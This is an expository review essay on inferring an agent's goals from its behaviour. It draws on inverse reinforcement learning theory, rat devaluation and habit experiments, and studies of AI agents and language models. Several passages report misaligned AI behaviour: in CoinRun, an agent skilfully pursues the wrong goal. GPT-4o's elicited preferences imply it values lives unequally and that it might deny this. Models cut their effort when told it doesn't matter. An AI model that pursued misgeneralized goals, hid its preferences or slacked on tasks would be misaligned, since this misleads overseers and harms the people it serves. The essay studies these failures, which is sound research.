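*P*<sub>π</sub> holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, *P*<sub>a</sub> holds those for action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The term (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* is the expected total discounted reward from each state when the agent follows its policy. So the formula means that taking *a* once and then returning to the policy never gives a better result than following the policy throughout.

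A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because every behaviour is then equally good. Different nonzero rewards can also pass it. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may be that only *x* is rewarding, or that another square *y* also carries a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path to *x* runs through it. Both explanations predict the same move from every square.

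In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which rewards lead to the same policy. The answer depends on what the observer assumes about how the agent chooses. Suppose the warehouse robot can carry a box by hand (worth 6), send it down a chute (worth 5) or leave it on the floor (worth 0). A perfect robot always carries the box, so an observer can't tell how it ranks the chute against the floor. A robot that makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often, will use the chute more than it leaves boxes on the floor, so its behaviour reveals more about its reward.

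For two standard models of noisy choice, Skalse and Abate show that the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the observer watched. Two changes to a reward leave such an agent's behaviour the same:

- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose the chute drops half the boxes in a red bin and half in a green one. It is worth 5 on average whether red pays 10 and green 0, or the other way round.
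- *Potential shaping* gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The additions cancel along any route, leaving a constant that depends only on where the agent started.

These changes to the reward can affect behaviour when the environment or the discount factor changes. If an engineer repairs the chute so that every box lands in the red bin, using it is worth 10 if the robot wants boxes in the red bin and 0 if it wants them in the green one. The robot will switch to the chute in the first case and go on carrying boxes in the second. The engineer could not have told which from its behaviour before the repair. Similarly, the additions in potential shaping cancel only for one discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that if the environment's workings differ in even one state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart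 as their measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions make no difference. This holds even when the change is tiny, but it is a worst-case result. An engineer who had some other reason to think the robot preferred red would consider that goal more likely than green.

The observer can also be wrong about how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate show that a method that assumes perfect choices tolerates no such error. A method based on one of the standard noisy models can still recover the ranking of policies if it assumes the wrong amount of noise, but not if the agent's mistakes follow a different pattern, as people's often do. For example, most methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although much behavioural research suggests that they don't.

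### What an experimenter can add

If the engineer had repaired the chute as an experiment, the robot's next choice would have shown which bin it was after. Amin and Singh study how much an observer can learn by designing such environments. They call an ambiguity "experimental" if another environment could remove it and "representational" if none could. For states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, changing the rewards to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 never changes an optimal agent's behaviour, so they regard representational ambiguity as superficial. A reward of zero in every state also fits any behaviour, however many experiments are run, and they exclude it.

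An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can remove the rest of the ambiguity:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. This halves the number of candidates for the best state, and repeating it leaves only one.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
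4. Adjust α until the agent is almost indifferent. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the reward for the state in question is then about 1 − α.

Because the experimenter can test all the states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of about 0.001, roughly 30 environments would be enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten to narrow down the gambles.

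Few experimenters can send an agent anywhere they like, but many can move the walls of a maze. In Amin and Singh's example, one new maze shows that *y* is rewarding. Another shows that the agent will go to *y* rather than *x* if *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11. If the discount factor were 0.8, *y* would have to be worth at least 0.8<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.21 times as much as *x*. Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 100-square mazes with a reward of 10 in one square and 1 in five others. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried misestimated some square's reward by more than 5.

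This helps anyone who can run experiments, but it depends on the assumptions that the agent knows how each new maze works and chooses the best route. If a wall moves and the agent doesn't notice, it will keep taking the old route, and the experimenter will mistake an outdated belief for a preference.

### Agents that may plan badly

Without the assumption that the agent chooses well, designing more environments no longer helps. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a reward *R* together with a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the result, *p*(*R*). For any planner, they define an opposite planner, −*p*, that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed. Then:

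$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

Suppose Wanda wants to win at chess and always plays the best move for winning. Lou wants to lose, but always plays the worst move for losing. Wanda perfectly maximizes her reward and Lou perfectly minimizes the opposite reward, so they play the same move in every position. An observer can't tell which of them is playing, however many positions they test.

If we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, the story about Lou is hardly more complicated than Wanda's, though most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. A program for Lou is a program for Wanda with two minus signs added. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the two lengths are close in any reasonable programming language, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help us choose between the stories.

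Some absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour are simpler than the sensible one. The agent might have no goal and a planner that just produces its actual behaviour, or it might want, at every moment, to do exactly what it then does. Both explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of a person needs much more, because it must also specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from details like these, and from people's disagreement about what counts as a mistake, that every sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it.

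They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what reasonable planning looks like, and that observation alone can't supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what other people want and when they have made a mistake.

On the most widely held theory of desire, wanting to lose means being disposed to do whatever one believes would make one lose. Lou never does any such thing, so arguably Lou doesn't want to lose, whatever label we put on the reward. This handles a planner that gets everything backwards, but ordinary irrationality is harder to interpret. A smoker who has failed to quit ten times might want to quit but have little self-control, or might want to smoke and enjoy making resolutions. Both explanations are consistent with the theory and with the smoker's record.

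### When the doubt is about beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer perfect knowledge of the environment and ask what it can infer about the agent's goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do nearly the reverse. In their main results, the observer can see the agent's utility and knows that the agent tries to maximize it, but is uncertain about the agent's beliefs, specifically its world model.

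In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works for patients with good and poor blood pressure. Some patients then start taking another drug that gives everyone who takes it good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose for these patients?

The example has five equally common types of patient, though nobody can see which type a patient is. Types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure naturally. The table shows which types recover in two possible world models, A and B:

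| Types that recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, in both models | 3, 4 (40%) | 1, 2, 4 (60%) |
| With the second drug, in model A | 4 (20%) | 1, 3, 4, 5 (80%) |
| With the second drug, in model B | 2, 3, 4, 5 (80%) | 1, 4 (40%) |

Both models make the same predictions before the change, so an AI with either model prefers treatment 1 and has the same record. With the second drug, an AI with model A will still choose treatment 1, while an AI with model B will switch to treatment 0. The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is naturally poor. The record doesn't show how these patients would respond if a drug improved it.

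The observer can still work out how large the disagreement could be. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and the second drug changes nothing for them. All of them recover on treatment 1 and half on treatment 0. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60% might recover on either treatment. So the AI must believe that treatment 1 will cure between 40% and 100% of patients and that treatment 0 will cure between 20% and 80%. The difference in favour of treatment 1 therefore lies between 40 − 80 = −40 and 100 − 20 = +80 percentage points. Without any record it could range from −100 to +100, so the record narrows the range but doesn't rule out either treatment.

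It would rule one out if more than two-thirds of the patients had good blood pressure to begin with, because the whole range would then favour treatment 1, given the same recovery rates among those patients. Bellot and colleagues give an exact general condition for when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind, and show that watching the AI in several environments narrows the range. They also prove that if the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision.

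These results assume that the AI's goal is recovery as the observer measures it. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has adopted its own, slightly different measure of health. Suppose a patient who recovers by the observer's measure has at least a 90% chance of also counting as healthy by the AI's. The lower limit on the difference in favour of treatment 1 then falls from −40 to −64 points. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, it falls to −100, and the record is useless for prediction. So even knowing the AI's goal perfectly isn't enough to predict what it will do after the change, and uncertainty about the goal adds to the uncertainty about its beliefs.

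### What a reward function can express

All these methods represent a goal as numbers, and it isn't obvious what the numbers mean. A reward of 7, for example, means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals with sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. Similarly, they suggest, a reward function is the form of a goal, and its meaning is a preference between policies.

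On this view, some of the underdetermination is harmless, because different reward functions can express the same preference. Abel and Ho illustrate potential shaping with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. If the runner likes improving but doesn't mind getting slower, the best plan is to alternate slow and fast days. If the runner dislikes getting slower just as much, alternating has no benefit, and the best plan is the same as with the marathon goal alone. An observer who can't tell whether the runner has these extra motives is missing a fact about how the runner represents the goal, but can still predict the training. In the warehouse example, however, "red pays 10" and "green pays 10" agreed only while the chute was random, so an engineer who didn't know which was true couldn't predict what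 the robot would do after the repair.

The usual kind of reward function also cannot express every preference. Such a function, called a Markov reward, depends only on the agent's current situation and not on how it got there. A task can divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a reward expresses that task if every acceptable policy earns more in total than every unacceptable one. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 proof, by Abel and other colleagues, that no Markov reward does this for some sets of acceptable policies.

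For example, suppose a delivery robot goes down corridor A and then corridor B, and should keep left in both or right in both. Let *a*<sub>L</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> be its rewards for keeping left and right in A, and *b*<sub>L</sub> and *b*<sub>R</sub> the same for B. The acceptable policies receive *a*<sub>L</sub> + *b*<sub>L</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> + *b*<sub>R</sub>, and the unacceptable ones receive *a*<sub>L</sub> + *b*<sub>R</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> + *b*<sub>L</sub>. Both pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both receive more than the two unacceptable ones. This problem disappears if the robot's current situation includes a record of which side it used in A.

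In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express, given certain assumptions about how rewards add up and what it means to prefer a policy. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. Other ways of writing goals, such as logical formulas about what happens over time, can express some goals that Markov rewards cannot.

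An observer who assumes that every goal is a Markov reward can therefore fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and still get its goal wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has always kept left in both corridors. A Markov reward that favours left in A and left in B explains every trip it has made. If a trolley then blocks the left side of corridor A, the fitted reward predicts that the robot will keep right in A and go back to the left in B, but a robot whose goal is to stay on one side will keep right in both.

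## How animal experiments test for a represented goal

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may want the pellets and believe that pressing produces them. Or it may press only out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering a press because pressing produced food in the past. A rat acting from habit would be like the warehouse network that linked camera views to movements without representing any outcome. Both rats could press equally often. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire requires experimental evidence that the action depends on both. Psychologists look for this evidence by changing only the belief or only the desire and seeing whether the animal presses less.

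### Spoiling the food

The outcome-devaluation test changes how much the animal wants the food. It has three steps:

1. A hungry animal learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lowers the food's value, either by making the animal ill after it eats the food or by letting it eat its fill.
3. The animal gets the lever back, but pressing now delivers nothing.

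The animal never has a chance to learn that pressing leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less in the third step, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is no longer worth having. A habit contains no information about the food, so an animal with only a habit would press as much as before. Abel and Ho suggest that combining earlier learning with new knowledge in this way is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

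In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. In the first experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods alternated within each session. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the other food. When the lever no longer delivered food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in both experiments. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

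Experimenters withhold the food during the test because tasting it could weaken a habit directly. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports that rats with earlier exposure to amphetamine, which promotes habits, kept pressing a lever when it delivered nothing, even though the food it had delivered now made them feel sick. They visited the food tray less often, so the aversion had worked. When the lever delivered the food again, the rats that had received no further drug pressed less, probably because the nasty food punished each press. If the researchers had run only that last test, they might have wrongly concluded that the rats' pressing was goal-directed.

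A stricter version uses two levers and two foods. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats ate their fill of one food and then had five minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered anything. Whether or not they had previously received cocaine, they pressed less on the lever that had produced that food, so they must have remembered which lever went with which food.

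### Breaking the link between pressing and food

Contingency degradation changes the belief that pressing produces food without changing how attractive the food is. Suppose a rat receives a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never receives one otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving it free pellets in 5% of the seconds in which it doesn't press. Pressing is followed by food as often as before, but the rat would now get just as much food without pressing.

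What the rat gains by pressing depends on both the belief and the value of the food:

$$\text{gain} = \big[P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})\big] \times \text{value of food}$$

If a pellet is worth 10, pressing for a second gains the rat 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The gain falls to 0.05 × 0 = 0 if the pellet's value is reduced to zero, or to 0 × 10 = 0 if free pellets are added instead.

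| | Outcome devaluation | Contingency degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that pressing produces food | Unchanged | Weakened |
| Value of the food | Lowered | Unchanged |
| Goal-directed animal | Presses less | Presses less |
| Animal with a habit | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |

A goal-directed rat presses less in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show whether its belief or its goal has changed. The experimenter knows because they chose which one to change. They can also check by offering the rat a pellet, which it will probably refuse after devaluation and eat after degradation. Someone who could only watch the market traders Asha and Ben could do neither. Giving the file-deleting AI agent an accurate inventory would be a similar test, because it would correct a false belief without changing the agent's goal.

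Free pellets could also reduce pressing by making the rat less hungry or keeping it busy at the food tray. An experimenter can control for this by training the rat on two levers that deliver different foods, then giving away only one of the foods. Pressing the lever for that food becomes pointless, so a goal-directed rat should press it less than the other.

### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that extended training made rats less sensitive to devaluation. They kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value, as if the goal no longer guided their behavior. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, so more practice doesn't always produce a habit.

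An explanation Dickinson offered in 1985 could account for such differences. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how the amount of food varies with the amount of pressing. On this account, losing that experience would weaken the rat's belief that pressing produces food. Dickinson noted that even brief training can produce habits if the reward rate depends only slightly on how much the animal presses.

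A 2011 experiment by Klossek and colleagues supports this explanation. Participants performed two actions to see two different video clips. During training, one group was free to choose between the actions, while the other practised one action at a time. The researchers matched how often the two groups performed each action, then showed participants one clip until they were tired of it. The group that had chosen freely now preferred the action that produced the other clip, while the second group chose both actions equally often, as if from habit.

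Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people through repetition alone. Tricomi and colleagues ran the first study that seemed to succeed. Participants pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos for one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Longer training led to more habitual pressing. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to induce habits this way, including attempts to replicate Tricomi's result.

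*The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that some apparent habits in these experiments come from weak devaluation. Experimenters can't force people to eat until they are sick of a snack, and some participants may be embarrassed to eat a lot. Someone who still wants M&Ms will keep pressing for them, and may seem to act from habit while pursuing a goal. The study replaced the snacks with money but again found no effect of longer training. Contingency degradation hasn't revealed an effect either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of extra training reduced their pressing as much as people with less training.

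*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that repetition made no difference to participants' sensitivity to devaluation, although they said their responses felt more automatic after practice. Three days may be too short, and the paper suggests that a measurable change might take weeks or months.

Unchanged lever pressing after a food is devalued is weaker evidence than a drop. A drop that is specific to the devalued food is hard to explain unless the animal represents that food. Unchanged pressing could mean that the animal has a habit, but it could also mean that the devaluation failed.

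### A cue for salt

In the tests so far, experimenters made a good food worse. Robinson and Berridge (2013) instead made a disgusting taste attractive in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as concentrated as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. The 12 rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

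After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. When the salt lever appeared the next day, without any salt, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the other two levers as before. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

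The rats had only ever found the salty solution disgusting, so a score for the lever based on past experience would have kept them away. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats had also learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, separately from how unpleasant it had been. This allowed them to respond differently to the same prediction when their bodies needed salt.

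This is good evidence that the rats represented salt, but weaker evidence that they approached the lever to get it. The lever wasn't salty, and touching it had never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge class the approach as Pavlovian, meaning that it is triggered by what the cue predicts, regardless of what the approach achieves. They think the rats would probably have kept responding this way even if it had made things worse for them. The rats may have had a cognitive representation, *salt is coming*, and an inborn tendency to approach signs of salt when they lacked it.

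The same possibility complicates the lever-press experiments. A rat might press less after devaluation because the lever reminds it of a food it now dislikes, rather than because it has worked out that pressing is pointless. Experimenters could check this with a single lever that the rat pushes left for one food and right for another. The lever would remind the rat of both foods equally, so if it avoided only the direction that produced the devalued food, that would suggest it knew what each movement produced.

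### Wanting and desire

The sodium-deprived rats responded to the salt lever without having tasted salt since becoming deprived. Rats that have to press a lever for their reward usually do need to taste it in their new state first. Steven Byrnes compares the two kinds of experiment in *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. In one experiment he describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have helped with their thirst and dry pellets would not. Other rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before training strongly preferred the lever.

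Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, explain this with two processes. Cues such as the salt lever can motivate an animal as soon as its bodily state changes. But when an animal acts because it knows what the action produces, it relies on the value it has assigned to the outcome, and hunger or thirst doesn't change that value directly. The animal has to learn the outcome's new value by consuming it in the new state, a process they call incentive learning. The theory also applies when hunger decreases. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry.

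Illness seems to work similarly. Dickinson ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, later drank too much wine, and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls, and gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had acquired the aversion overnight, but it didn't affect his plans until he came across watermelon again.

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, uses experiments on incentive learning to argue that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire, because the two influence action differently. According to Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Butlin's reason is that hunger acts indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding. Matthen instead regards hunger as a desire to eat that doesn't derive from any other desire. A hungry professor due at a PhD examination can weigh eating against being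 on time and decide to wait, which suggests that hunger gives the professor a reason to eat rather than simply forcing them to.

Experiments by Balleine in 1992 suggest that hunger can also affect behavior directly. Rats pressed a lever to gain access to food, then opened a flap to reach it. Some had trained while hungry and had never eaten this food when full. When tested full, they still pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were tested hungry opened the flap often but pressed the lever slowly. One could call the influences on both actions desires, or only the influence on lever pressing. Either way, a researcher who knew only that a rat was hungry could predict whether it would open the flap better than whether it would press the lever.

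Researchers also disagree about why the flap and the lever differ. Byrnes suggests that distance from the reward matters. The salt arrived as soon as its lever withdrew, and the food was just behind the flap, but a rat that had pressed a lever still had to walk to the food and open the flap. If distance is the reason, the difference may be one of degree. Dayan and Berridge report another explanation, from Daw and colleagues. A rat may be able to work out that sugar water would be good when it's thirsty, but be so unsure of this that an old habit controls its behaviour until a taste removes the doubt. The rat would then have had the right goal before the taste, and the test would have missed it.

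### How specific the goal is

Devaluation can also show how specific an animal's goal is. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before each test, they had 45 minutes to drink that flavour or another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other, although they had drunk similar amounts of each. Their goal was therefore more specific than food or drink in general.

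An animal's goal could also become less specific with practice. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training might blur a representation of, say, watermelon into one of *juicy, pleasant food*. Making the animal averse to watermelon would then leave the goal intact. The animal would keep working for watermelon, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had a habit. But information about the whole category should still affect a blurred goal. Dayan and Berridge give the example of a person on a London street who is drawn by the smell of cooking but can't tell what the food is. A newspaper report that London street food is unhygienic might put them off, even though it isn't about that particular smell.

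Even the flavour test leaves open how specific the mice's goal was. If they worked for a vanilla drink, they might have wanted the taste of vanilla or a nourishing drink that tasted of vanilla, and drinking their fill would have reduced the value of both. To separate these goals, an experimenter could let the mice learn that one lever produces a vanilla drink without calories and another produces an unflavoured drink with calories, then see which lever they prefer. Testing other possibilities, such as a preference for the drink's texture, would take another experiment.

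## What the behaviour of AI systems shows about their goals

To learn whether a mouse works for the taste of vanilla or for the calories, an experimenter has to offer one without the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment on AI agents trained to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, much like the imaginary warehouse robot that kept filling the shelf nearest the door.

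### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent can fail in a new setting because its skills no longer work there, which in CoinRun would mean running into enemies or getting stuck. The CoinRun agent instead kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place, a failure that Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. They think it might be the more dangerous failure, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

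The agent's score may not show whether it is trying to get coins. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that ignores coins still picks some up. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59% of levels. This is weak evidence that it was trying to get coins, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels and the trained agent ran past coins that it could have taken.

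More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins wherever they were placed. So these networks could learn to pursue coins, but when the coin was always at the end, running to the end earned the same reward.

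Langosco and colleagues make the distinction between a wrong goal and a lost skill precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing some reward, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without any aim. They tested this on a small grid in which any square could be the goal. One simulated agent reliably walked to where its goal had been in training, and the comparison gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was only 7% for another agent, which had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. But the comparison uses only the path, so a table listing the right move for every square would score as high as an agent that represented its destination.

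A rival description of the CoinRun agent says that it has no goal, only a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. The end of the level is just where this habit takes it. Moving the coin doesn't rule this out. In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, and it ran straight through in all 114 trials. This shows that it wasn't aiming for the wall, but a habit would have taken it through too. A level in which the player has to go left before it can reach the end would tell us more:

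| What the agent learned | Coin in the middle | End wall lets it through | Route to the end starts by going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal of reaching the wall | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes left first |
| A goal of getting as far right as possible | Runs past the coin | Runs through | Goes left first |
| A habit of pressing right | Runs past the coin | Runs through | Gets stuck |

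In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of many different mazes. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. Reaching the corner of a maze usually requires some moves away from it, so a habit of heading up and right wouldn't be enough. By Ward's standard of flexibility, the evidence that the agent represents a destination is stronger here than in CoinRun. The devaluation test that psychologists use on rats is harder to apply to either agent, because their weights stay fixed after training and they have no obvious way to learn that coins or cheese have become worthless.

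Even the part of a system that evaluates situations may not show what determines the system's behaviour. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was still to come and helped to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. A researcher who treated those estimates as a guide to the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but the actor kept it running.

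### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers can simply ask a language model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

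$$P = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

*P* is the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y*, and Φ is a standard function that turns *d*/*s* into a probability. If both variances are 0.5 and *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time, or 98% if the gap is 2.

One sign of consistent preferences is the absence of cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles, but fewer than 1% did in the largest models. Larger models' choices also fitted a single set of utilities better, and they came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest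 models gave the answer that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether such results depended on how they asked. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings stayed much the same in seven languages, with different wordings and labels, and when the questions followed long passages of unrelated code. But the order of the options sometimes mattered. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first, though it always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that picking the first option is how the model expresses indifference, which seems plausible in this case.

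Some inconsistency is harder to explain. The fitted model assumes that each outcome has one underlying utility and that departures from it are random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption and found patterns in the departures, even among answers to the same prompt with the options in the same order. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. A person might similarly rank hotels by price when they all have a pool and by comfort when they don't. If a language model switches between rankings in this way, an average of them could mispredict its choice in a particular context.

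Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, where models estimated what *someone else* would pay for things. If a model estimates that a person would pay £120 for one hotel room and £90 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay £30 to swap the second for the first. The models' estimates were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarize them faithfully. This is a fault in the models' beliefs about another person's desires, so it tells us little about the models' own desires.

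Beliefs about other people's desires also complicate Mazeika's results. The researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians and calculated a set of utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The model presumably relied on rough knowledge of what Sanders wants, without coming to want those things itself. When the same model answers as itself, a consistent ranking could likewise come from knowledge of what a helpful assistant would say.

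One way to test whether these preferences are goals is to see whether they affect anything besides the models' answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms that the utilities predict new choices, with an average accuracy of 94% across seven recent models and four subjects, including religion and animals. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. It therefore seems too early to treat the rankings as goals, even though they are real and fairly stable patterns in the models' answers.

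### Reported motivation and actual effort

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) compared what models said about their motivation with what they did. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. They tended to give high ratings to tasks like explaining computer code and low ones to tasks like counting to a billion. Their ratings were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.88 between first and second attempts.

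The researchers then gave the models pairs of tasks in separate sessions and told them to choose one and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. However, the researchers stopped each model as soon as it chose, so this part of the study shows only that the models' ratings agree with their stated choices.

In another part, the models did the tasks, and a language model graded the results. Ratings from before a task correlated with overall performance at 0.33, apparent effort at 0.31 and the length of the answer at 0.18. The ratings therefore account for about 11% of the variation in performance. Ability may explain some of this correlation, because the tasks included physical and illegal ones that the models couldn't or shouldn't do. A model that knows it can't do a task might rate it low and then do it badly, regardless of what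 it wants.

Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a sentence to the same tasks. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference reduced its effort and performance. Promising it $1,000 made it more likely to choose a task, but attempts to motivate models had mixed effects on how well they performed. The added sentences changed behaviour, but the experiments don't show whether they did so by changing a goal. A model told that there was "no point in trying hard" might take this as a fact about the task or as permission to do less.

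The ratings may also partly reflect text about people in the models' training data. They correlated at 0.47 with human participants' views of how motivated a typical human would be. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a text-only system can't do.

### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort in a way that takes ability into account. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

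$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To find out what the model could achieve, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes similar errors and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

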